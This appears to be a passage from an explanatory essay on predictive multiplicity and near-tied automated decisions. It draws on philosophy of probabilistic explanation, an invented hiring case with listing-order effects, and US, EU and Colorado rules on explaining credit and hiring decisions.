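A single model may not be enough even with this measure. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) trained 100 models for each task. They averaged the probabilities from a few of them, took the distance of that average from 50%, and subtracted the average change at nearby points. This predicted disagreement among all 100 models better than the distance or the local changes did alone, and using five models instead of one improved the prediction considerably. They also used the measure to choose which predictions a person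 should review. On a paraphrase recognition task, this review procedure missed about 40% of the wrong predictions with one model, 25% with three and 15% with all 100.

### Whether the disagreement reaches the final decision

A person often makes the final decision after seeing a model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether it matters which model supplied the score. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants to a selective US university from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants.

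Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect was not statistically significant. Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently produce larger effects.

The result rules out an effect much above one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one point would still have raised their chances by about a quarter. The models also differed in their training data, not their seed, as one was trained on a single year of admissions and the other on two.

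Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or relied on them but discounted small differences. The university presented the scores as a rough signal and didn't use them as a cutoff. Where a score decides the outcome automatically, no officer can discount it, so the choice of model affects the applicant directly. The experiment also doesn't show that the officers' decisions had determinate reasons, since it didn't test whether another officer would have decided the same way.

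### A reason in the evidence and a reason in the model

Suppose 70% of retrained models would approve a loan, but the lender has deployed one that refuses it because debt outweighs income. One side of the argument holds that the evidence gives no reason for this refusal. Cooper and colleagues argue that when models split evenly on a person, the training process doesn't provide enough confidence to justify either outcome. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, adds that the developer could just as well have chosen a similarly accurate model that would have decided the case differently. On this view, a reason has to justify the decision, so something in the training data and the applicant's record would have to support refusal over approval, whichever of the equally good models the lender had deployed.

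The other side replies that a reason is whatever explains the deployed model's decision, even if a model from another training run would have decided differently. If lowering the applicant's debt raises the score enough for approval, and rewording the application changes nothing, then debt explains the refusal. Similarly, when a strict loan officer refuses someone because of debt, the refusal has a basis even if a more lenient colleague would have approved the loan.

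Both claims can be true of the same refusal, but the comparison with loan officers is imperfect. A strict officer may be able to defend her standard, perhaps by pointing to past defaults, whereas nobody can defend one seed's weights over equally accurate weights from another. The lender can therefore say that its model refused the loan because of debt, but not that the evidence showed debt was the more important consideration.

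The argument from the evidence can also be taken too far. All the retrained models may count debt against the applicant, even though 70% of them give income more weight. Debt is then a determinate reason for refusal across training runs as well as within one model. Only the relative weight of debt and income depends on the seed, although that weighting decided the case. The argument also depends on how many models disagree. The evidence favours refusal much more clearly if one retrained model in a thousand would have approved the loan than if half of them would have.

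A lender with a single model can test only what influenced that model's decision. To find out whether the evidence favours refusal, it has to train other models. Averaging their probabilities makes the decision depend less on any one random seed. But if the models split evenly and are equally confident on each side, the average will be close to 50%, so the combined decision will be nearly tied even though each model's decision looked clear.

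Singh and Castillo would settle such cases by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Like the presumption of innocence, this principle gives a reason for the rule but not for the prediction. On the 2019 releases, the rule wrongly classed 28% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% for the scoring models from which the search began. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for those models.

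## Explaining an outcome that was close to a coin toss

An employer may have to explain a close decision even if a random draw or the listing order settled it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what counts as explaining a chance event, such as the decay of a particular atom. The answer affects which parts of a close decision anyone can explain.

Suppose 20 engineers apply for a job. A model scores each résumé separately, and only Wilson and Harris, the two applicants with an engineering licence, reach a final comparison, where the model samples its answer. It chooses Wilson in 71% of runs when he is listed first and 33% when he is listed second, which averages to 52% if each order is used equally often. In the run that decides the hire, Wilson is listed first and gets the job.

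### Making the outcome probable

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel held that an explanation must show that the event was to be expected, "if not definitely, then at least with reasonable certainty". Neither 52% nor 71% amounts to reasonable certainty, so by this standard nobody can explain Wilson's win. In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Theories*, Sober reads Hempel as requiring only a probability above 50%. On that reading, Wilson's win has an explanation, but a win for Harris on the same run would not have had one.

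Hempel also required people to use the most specific probability that their knowledge allows. Someone who knows that Wilson came first must use 71%, not 52%. If he had won from second place, someone who knew the order would have had to use 33% and could not have explained the result, although someone who didn't know the order could have explained it using 52%.

In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), Railton rejects this dependence on what people know. He would say that if every run has a probability of either 71% or 33%, no run has a probability of 52%.

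The 52% is still useful, however. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on how someone describes the case. Over 200 runs, 100 in each order, predicting 52% for every run gives 104 wins for Wilson. Predicting 71% when Wilson comes first and 33% in the other order gives the same total, and also the right number within each order. The 52% therefore describes the model's choices when the order is left open.

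A more serious problem is that Hempel's standard treats outcomes of the same process differently. Railton imagines a random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Under Hempel's standard, we could explain why it stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black or at any particular red stop, although it had to stop somewhere. Similarly, if five finalists each had a 20% chance, the model would have to choose one of them, and nobody could explain the choice under his standard.

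### Describing the process

Richard Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, proposed that we understand a chance outcome by understanding the process that produced it, and that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain. Railton sees no basis for the exception, since the same process can produce both virtually certain and virtually impossible events.

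Railton's own account uses the example of a uranium atom that decays during a short interval, although such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average. The explanation derives a law about the probability of decay from the physics of the nucleus, uses it to calculate this atom's probability of decaying in that interval, and adds that the atom did decay. It doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it.

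In Wilson's case, the law comes from how the model turns scores into probabilities. With Wilson first, his score is 0.90 higher than Harris's, which gives him a 71% probability. The last part of the explanation is that the draw selected him. If it had selected Harris, only that part would have been different.

Everything in this explanation may be true, but an account that fits either result can't contain a reason for Wilson over Harris. Wesley Salmon, another defender of improbable explanations, discussed the principle that the same circumstances can't explain one outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another, which would rule out such accounts. He found it intuitive but rejected it, because a single chance process can produce both outcomes. But a determinate reason must meet a similar condition, since the same consideration can't favour both Wilson over Harris and Harris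 over Wilson.

Salmon focused more on the factors that change an outcome's probability. In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) distinguishes raising a probability from making it high. If a spelling mistake cut Wilson's chances from 80% to 71%, his win would still be likely, but the mistake would be a poor explanation for it.

In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) describes a soldier who develops leukaemia after watching an atomic bomb test at close range. His chance of the disease was far below 1%, but much higher than other people's. Salmon argues that this difference helps explain the leukaemia, together with the radiation that connects the bomb to the soldier's cells. The listing order likewise helps explain the model's decision, because moving from second place to first raises Wilson's chances from 33% to 71%. To complete the explanation, an engineer would have to trace how the order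 affects the scores inside the network.

### Explaining the odds but not the winner

Woodward (2025) argues in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* that probabilities never explain single outcomes. In his view, an explanation shows what the outcome depended on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. Quantum mechanics shows how a particle's chance of passing through a barrier depends on the barrier and on the particle's energy. That explains the chance, but not why any one particle got through.

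The model's odds have this kind of explanation. Wilson's log-odds of winning are 0.90 when he is listed first and -0.71 when he is listed second. They average 0.09, and his position shifts them by 0.80 in either direction. If another relevant certificate added 0.5 to his log-odds, he would win about 80% of the time when listed first and 45% when listed second, or 62% overall. An investigator who checks such predictions can explain why the odds were nearly even, and what would have changed them, without explaining why the winner won.

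Railton and Woodward would let the employer make the same true statements about the model, but they disagree about whether adding "and the draw selected Wilson" explains why he won. Woodward argues that this extra claim makes no difference to how we should judge a theory. It also makes little difference to Harris, because it doesn't explain why the draw didn't select him.

The listing order changed the odds a lot, but it doesn't follow that it explains the single outcome better. Woodward's discussion of paresis shows why. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about a quarter of them. A patient with paresis would not have developed it without syphilis, so syphilis explains it despite the low probability. But if another cause had given the patient a 10% chance of paresis anyway, and syphilis raised the chance to 35%, we couldn't conclude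 that syphilis caused this patient's paresis. Wilson's case is like this second one, because he wins a third of the time even when he is listed second.

An engineer who has recorded the random draw could swap the résumés and apply the same draw again. But the result may depend on how the program assigns draws to candidates. If draws run from 0 to 1 and Wilson always gets the lowest numbers, he wins with any draw below 0.71 when his résumé comes first and below 0.33 when it comes second. He would still win after the swap in about 46% of the cases he won when listed first.

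If the lowest numbers go to whoever comes first, Wilson wins from second place only with a draw of 0.67 or more. He wins from both places if the draw is between 0.67 and 0.71, so only about 6% of his first-place wins would also be wins from second place. Both programs use the same probabilities, so whether first place made the difference on this run can depend on how the program assigns the numbers, which has nothing to do with the candidates or with how strongly the model favours first place.

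### Why Wilson rather than Harris

David Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. He distinguishes plain questions, such as why he visited Melbourne, from contrastive ones, such as why he went there rather than to Oxford. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy helps answer the plain question, but it would also have been part of the causal history of a trip to Oxford. An invitation from Monash University, in Melbourne, answers the contrastive question.

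Lewis concludes that we can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than its alternative. If the draw is a matter of chance, the licence, the scores and the listing order are part of the history of Wilson's win, but they would equally have been part of the history of a win for Harris. They therefore don't explain why Wilson won rather than Harris. Lewis says this holds whatever the probabilities are, so it would still hold if Wilson had a 99% chance. *The Explanation of Chance Events* adds that a chance event can have an explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason, if its chance was fixed beforehand.

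Lewis counts negative information as explanatory. If a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, learning that the agent's presence was a coincidence can be informative. Likewise, if tests support it, telling Harris that "no difference between your qualifications settled this" gives Harris some information about the causes of the outcome.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton finds a fault in Lewis's test for contrastive explanations. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, Monash's invitation could not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. But it would still pass the test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

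Lipton looks instead for a cause on one side of the contrast that has no counterpart on the other. The licence is such a cause when Wilson is compared with Taylor, an applicant who has no licence and didn't reach the final. Wilson and Harris both have the licence, and the obvious difference between them is that Wilson appeared first. If Wilson had appeared second and still won, Harris would have had the advantage of appearing first, so position couldn't have explained the result.

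Lipton's approach also works for comparisons between runs. If Wilson won when he came first and Harris won when the order was reversed, the order may explain why the results differed. If both runs used the same order and wording, only the random draw can explain the difference. The choice of comparison matters because whatever two runs share can't explain why their results differed.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects Lewis's compromise. If we can explain chance events at all, he argues, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. Sober gives his criterion for when a fact X is relevant to why E happened rather than A:

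P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

In other words, we assume that one of the two outcomes occurred and ask whether X changes the probability that it was E. Being first raises the probability that Wilson wins from 52% to 71%, so it is relevant to why he won rather than Harris. The fact that both finalists have a licence is irrelevant if the probability would still be 52% without it. In a later chapter, *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Hitchcock considers Adam, who eats an apple because he is hungry. Hunger may explain why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than a pear.

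Sober objects that a relevant factor may not explain an outcome, because it may have made that outcome less likely. If Wilson won from second place, his position would have lowered his chance of winning from 52% to 33%, but Hitchcock's criterion would still count it as relevant. Sober requires the factor to help cause the outcome and to leave it more probable than the alternative. First place passes because it gives Wilson a 71% chance of winning, while second place fails because it gives him only a 33% chance. By this standard, tossing a fair coin can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails, because both were equally likely.

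Sober also suggests measuring the strength of such an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities. The difference is 42 percentage points when Wilson is listed first, but only 4 when the order is balanced, because the résumés barely favour him. If those 4 points come from something relevant, such as a slightly better record on large projects, there is a determinate reason for choosing Wilson. But that reason is much weaker than the effect of his position, and the employer would mislead Harris by citing it alone.

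Hitchcock and Sober make a good case that Lewis's ban is too strict. It would be strange to say that nothing explains why a heavily biased coin landed heads rather than tails. But their argument mostly supports an explanation based on the tie-breaker. That explanation shows how the odds came to favour Wilson on this run, but not that he was the better candidate or that first place decided the outcome.

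### A run without sampling

One objection is that a model needn't involve chance. At temperature 0, if rounding is also controlled, the same prompt always gives the same answer. The 71% and 33% might then be the shares of wins over 1,000 paraphrases in each order. For the prompt the employer used, the answer would always be Wilson, and an engineer could derive it from the prompt, the weights and the arithmetic.

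The objection is correct about causes. The derivation gives Wilson's win a probability of 100%, which meets even Hempel's standard. Sober argues that a true deterministic theory explains every contrast between the actual outcome and its alternatives, so it also explains why the model chose Wilson rather than Harris. Railton's account no longer applies, because he holds that chance can't explain what doesn't happen by chance. Strictly, his account also excludes sampled runs that use a pseudo-random generator, because the seed determines the draws. The probabilities still describe how often the model makes each choice, but they don't show that any single choice was undetermined.

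A complete derivation can be a poor answer to the question. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full deduction of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the conditions are also needed for the car to run normally, so he can't tell from the deduction what to repair. He would learn more from an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Harris would have the same difficulty with a record of billions of multiplications, most of which would have been needed whoever won.

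The engineer could instead swap the résumés and run the model again. If it now chooses Harris, that answer has an equally complete derivation. Comparing the two runs shows that the order made the difference for this wording, which neither derivation shows by itself. If the model still chooses Wilson, the order did not decide this case, and the engineer has to test whether other wordings would reverse the choice. When the model runs without sampling, the engineer can therefore find out what a single outcome depended on.

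Salmon warns against confusing requests for scientific explanation with requests for justification. When someone asks why one employee got a larger raise than another, a good answer might be that she had been paid less than a male colleague for the same work. That answer justifies the raise as well as explaining it, whereas deriving a model's output would only explain the output.

A determinate reason, unlike a mere cause, has to keep favouring the same candidate after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the résumés. Wilson's licence passes this test because it still favours him over Taylor after the swap. Being listed first fails, since it then favours Harris instead. The full derivation can't pass or fail as a whole, because it mixes relevant and irrelevant facts and applies to only one exact prompt.

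Sober makes a related point about drawing 1,000 balls from an urn in which 20% are green and 80% are red. A deterministic account might need a separate physical explanation for every draw. That account would be more detailed than the percentages, but it would not show what the draws had in common. Similarly, someone with the engineer's 2,000 derivations, one for each paraphrase and order, would still have to work out that the résumés were nearly balanced and that the one listed first usually won.

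### What can be explained

The following list orders the parts of the decision by how strong the case is that each has a reason, starting with the strongest.

1. The shortlist. Wilson and Harris reached the final because they had engineering licences and the other applicants did not. This is a determinate reason for preferring either of them to Taylor, provided that the licence is relevant to the job and keeps its effect when the wording changes.

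2. The distribution. The odds were nearly even because the two résumés gave Wilson an average lead of only 0.09. The employer can cite the strengths that balanced each other if changing them moves the odds as predicted. These are reasons for considering both candidates seriously, and for Wilson over Harris they leave at most a slight preference.

3. The tie-breaker. Coming first raised Wilson's chances from 33% to 71%. This explains why the odds favoured him on a run in that order, but it is a cause without being a reason, and it would have favoured Harris if he had come first.

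4. The single outcome. If the model sampled its answer, the employer can say that Wilson had a 71% chance and that the draw selected him, and there may be nothing more to say about why it didn't select Harris. If the model ran without sampling, an engineer can trace the causes and may find that the order or the wording decided the result. Neither account gives Harris a reason why Wilson should have won.

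## What to tell a person affected by a close decision

Before the employer writes to Harris, it needs to find out whether the model had a relevant reason to choose Wilson, and whether it still chose Wilson for that reason when the order and wording changed. The tests described so far can support three conclusions.

| Verdict | What the tests show | What the employer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned | A relevant difference favours the winner, who wins most runs in every order and wording | This difference decided the outcome |
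| Weakly reasoned | A relevant difference gives the winner a lead, but the order or wording can reverse the choice | This difference counted in his favour, but something irrelevant could have outweighed it |
| Picked | Neither candidate has a lead large enough to matter, or the lead comes from something irrelevant | We found no difference in merit that settled the outcome |

The tests may also show that a relevant difference favours Harris, who lost. In that case the employer should reconsider the decision instead of explaining it.

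### A worked example

The case of Wilson and Harris and all the results below are invented. The employer repeats the final comparison 400 times with the original settings, with Wilson first in 200 runs and Harris first in the other 200. Each run uses a different paraphrase of the instructions, checked for changes of meaning, so the runs are roughly independent. The formulas for stance and pull are the same as for yes/no answers, with the two orders in place of the two words.

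| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's share when he comes first | 142 / 200 | 71% |
| Wilson's share when he comes second | 66 / 200 | 33% |
| Average | (71% + 33%) / 2 | 52%, give or take 4.5 points |
| Stance | 0.71 + 0.33 − 1 | 0.04, give or take 0.09 |
| Order pull | 0.71 − 0.33 | 0.38, give or take 0.09 |

The margin of error for the average is 1.96 × ½ × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 200) = 0.045, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.5% to 56.5%. The employer decided before the test to treat any true share between 40% and 60% as a tie, and the whole interval falls inside that range. With a stricter range of 45% to 55%, the result would be unresolved, and the employer would need about 900 runs to confirm a tie, even if the average stayed at 52%.

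Two runs that list the candidates in the same order result in different choices 43% of the time, compared with 57% when the order is reversed in one of them. Reversing the order therefore adds only 14 percentage points. The other differences come from the sampling and the paraphrases.

The employer also changes the content of the résumés. Deleting the engineering licence from either one cuts that candidate's average share to 15%, so the licence matters, but it helps both men equally. When the employer swaps the names on the résumés, the share for Wilson's original résumé stays close to 52%, so there is no sign that the names affected the model's choice of Wilson.

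If Wilson had won 82% of runs from first place and 48% from second, his average would have been 65%, with an interval entirely above 60%. The decision would then have been weakly reasoned, provided that his lead came from something relevant. If he had won 90% and 70%, respectively, it would have been reasoned.

### Two letters to Harris

The employer could send either of these letters.

| Misleading | Supported by the tests |
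|---|---|
| We chose Mr Wilson because he holds an engineering licence, has ten years of experience and has a strong record of project work. | We shortlisted you and Mr Wilson because you both hold an engineering licence. Our software then compared you, and we found no difference in your qualifications that settled the result. When we repeated the comparison 400 times, it chose him 52% of the time, which we treat as a tie. It tended to choose whichever of you we listed first, and in the comparison we used, that was Mr Wilson. This made his selection more likely, but we can't tell whether it decided the outcome. |

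Every statement about Wilson in the first letter to Harris is true, but the word "because" makes the letter misleading, since Harris has the same merits. Harris might spend a year improving his record of project work, thinking it was the reason he didn't get the job. The employer can check a draft by swapping the two names. If the letter would work equally well if Harris had won, it doesn't explain why he lost.

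### Other ways to settle a tie

The employer may not want the listing order to influence its next close decision. It has several alternatives, and a different factor would determine the outcome under each.

| Response | What settles the outcome | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie | Nothing yet | Someone still has to fill the vacancy |
| Abstain | Whatever happens by default | The default may favour one side |
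| Pass the case to a person | That person's judgement | It costs time, and the person may have biases too |
| Average over both orders | Whatever lead remains | The lead may have an irrelevant source |
| Draw lots openly | Chance, at even odds | It ignores any small difference in merit |

Having the model abstain works well when waiting does little harm, as when a doctor can order another scan. Abstaining is less neutral for a loan, because without a decision the applicant gets no money. Passing the case to a person makes most sense if that person can learn something new, for example by interviewing both finalists for a job. Someone who reads only the same two résumés faces the same close call, and may follow the model's choice if they can see it.

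All of these responses except averaging require a threshold for what counts as close, and that threshold creates new boundaries, as Lamport showed. The employer should at least set the threshold before it knows who would benefit.

### Whether averaging supplies a reason

If the employer can read the model's scores, it can average Wilson's log-odds over the two orders. He is ahead by 0.09 on average, so a rule based on the average will name him in either order. If the employer can only count choices, averaging doesn't guarantee a stable answer. If Wilson's true average is 52%, a new batch of 400 runs would give Harris more wins about one time in five.

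The case for averaging is that its result, like a determinate reason, doesn't change with the order of the options. When one option is worth 5.1 and the other 5, averaging selects the better one. The reason for that choice is the difference in value, which existed before the averaging but which the order could have hidden.

If the options are equally good, the same rule will still produce a winner. A lead of 0.09 might come from a phrase in Wilson's résumé or from the paraphrases the employer used. Runoff, which also ignores the original order of the options, has the same limitation. An order-invariant rule can therefore make the decision depend on a reason if there is one, but otherwise it only makes the tie-breaker consistent.

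To find out which has happened, the employer has to trace the remaining lead to something in the résumés. Such a small lead is hard to trace, because even confirming that it exists would take thousands of runs. A consistent tie-breaker can also be worse for the losing candidate, because it will go against the same person every time.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argue that a single arbitrary decision doesn't normally wrong the person it affects. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary", including "unpredictable" and "not bound by rules", and conclude that a complaint of arbitrariness makes most sense if it means the decision-maker used a method poorly suited to its own aims. An employer with a bad screening tool may reject good applicants, but it owes them no general duty to pursue its own interests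 efficiently. It can still wrong them in other ways, such as by discriminating by race or abandoning criteria it had announced.

By this definition, choosing Wilson may not have been arbitrary. If the two men are equally good, no other method would have served the employer better than letting the order decide. The choice can therefore make sense for the employer even though there was no determinate reason to prefer Wilson. Harris would have a stronger complaint if the employer had promised to choose on merit alone or had sent him the misleading letter.

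Creel and Hellman think that scale makes a moral difference. They note that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screening provider. If one tool wrongly rejects a person, most of a job market may then be closed to them. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, especially when the opportunity is important. Exclusion by an arbitrary tool has no justification, and even exclusion by a tool that serves its users well may not have a good enough one.

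Suppose Harris applies to ten employers that all use the same model, and at each one he faces an equally good rival. If the model has a slight but consistent lean against something in his résumé, and every employer averages over the orders in which the candidates are presented, he could lose all ten times. If each employer instead held its own even draw between the two candidates, his chance of losing all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

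This is the main reason Creel and Hellman recommend randomness. Their proposal relies on predictive multiplicity. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model selects all of them except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. Juan never gets an interview if every employer uses the first model. Drawing one of the two models at random for each decision gives both applicants a chance, with little or no loss of accuracy.

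They add that each person selected is still selected for a reason, because the chosen model ranked them among the best. But this reason applies only within that model. If Juan asks why Alice got an interview and he did not, part of the answer is that the draw produced a model that favoured her. Drawing a model may also spread opportunities less widely than drawing lots between the candidates, because similar models often make the same mistakes, as Singh and Castillo's recidivism models did.

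One objection to lotteries is that a person who loses something important deserves a reason for the loss. Creel and Hellman reply that the employer can have a good reason for using a lottery, such as fairness, even though no reason determines who wins the draw. Ganesh and colleagues similarly distinguish randomness that someone introduces on purpose from arbitrariness that nobody controls. The sampled decision between Wilson and Harris was already a lottery, but the listing order gave Wilson a 71% chance, and neither man knew about it. An open draw would have given each man a 50% chance.

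A lottery loses little when the options are close. If one candidate is worth 5.1 and the other 5, an even draw loses 0.05 on average compared with always choosing the better one. The loss grows with the difference between the candidates, so the employer should draw lots only among finalists it has already found nearly equal. It should also record the draw, or let the candidates watch it, so that nobody can repeat it until a favourite wins.

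### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The law in many places requires some decision-makers to explain their decisions, whether or not an arbitrary decision would wrong anyone. In the United States, Regulation B entitles people whom a lender refuses credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

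The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes core changes to the rules on discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not to the duty to give reasons. The CFPB has archived its 2023 circular on that duty, *Adverse action notification requirements*, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

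A lender can meet these requirements without revealing that a case was close. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and report the largest shortfalls. The loan applicant's four strengths added up to 4.1 and the four weaknesses to −4.2. If the borderline applicants average zero on every factor, the lender would list existing debt, recent credit applications, the size of the loan and a short credit history. An applicant with the same weaknesses and no strengths would get an identical notice, despite missing approval by 4.2 instead of 0.1.

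The lender could not write only that the case was close. Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score, and "the case was close" is no more specific. But nothing in the commentary prevents the lender from adding this to the principal reasons. A truthful notice could list the four factors, then state that the application fell just short and that a slightly smaller loan would have been enough.

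A proper notice is harder to write when a tie-breaker settled the refusal. Suppose a lender has money for one more loan, and a language model chooses between two similar applicants by the order of their files. A notice that lists only the rejected applicant's debt leaves out what separated him from the successful one. The commentary requires the actual reasons, even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. One could argue that the order of the files is therefore a reason the lender must disclose, or that it isn't a "factor" because nobody intended the system to score it.

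The commentary comes closest to a rule for close calls when it discusses applications in a "gray band", where the score alone doesn't decide the outcome. The lender then judges the applicant's record, and if it refuses the application, its reasons must come from both the scoring and the judgement. By analogy, a lender that drew lots among borderline applicants should report both the draw and the factors that put the applicant in the band, though the commentary doesn't discuss lotteries.

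### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), explains that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

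The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation and would often reveal a close call. An applicant who learns that a slightly smaller loan would have been approved also learns that the refusal was narrow. European law therefore encourages providers more than Regulation B does to say that a case was close, though the court didn't require such information in every case.

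Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result would not necessarily reveal a tie-breaker such as the order of two files, because that order is not obviously anyone's personal data. The duty to describe the procedure actually applied fits that case better. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must also explain any discrepancy between the actual result of its profiling and the one it communicated. A letter put together afterwards from the winner's merits would be hard to reconcile with either duty.

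The GDPR may change, but EU governments have so far agreed only on a negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

Under a separate right in the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Lawmakers kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed some obligations for high-risk systems, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the delay affects this right in practice.

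### Notices to rejected job applicants

Regulation B covers credit, so it wouldn't help Harris. A new Colorado law would help him if he lived there and the decision were made on or after January 1, 2027. When an automated system materially influences a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). The letter based on the 400 runs would explain that role to Harris better than the list of Wilson's merits would.

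The Colorado law also lets people ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to override the system. The state has now adopted rules on when a company may decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Harris would have more reason to ask for a review if he knew the model had barely distinguished him from Wilson. An employer that wants to avoid reviews therefore has an incentive not to tell him.
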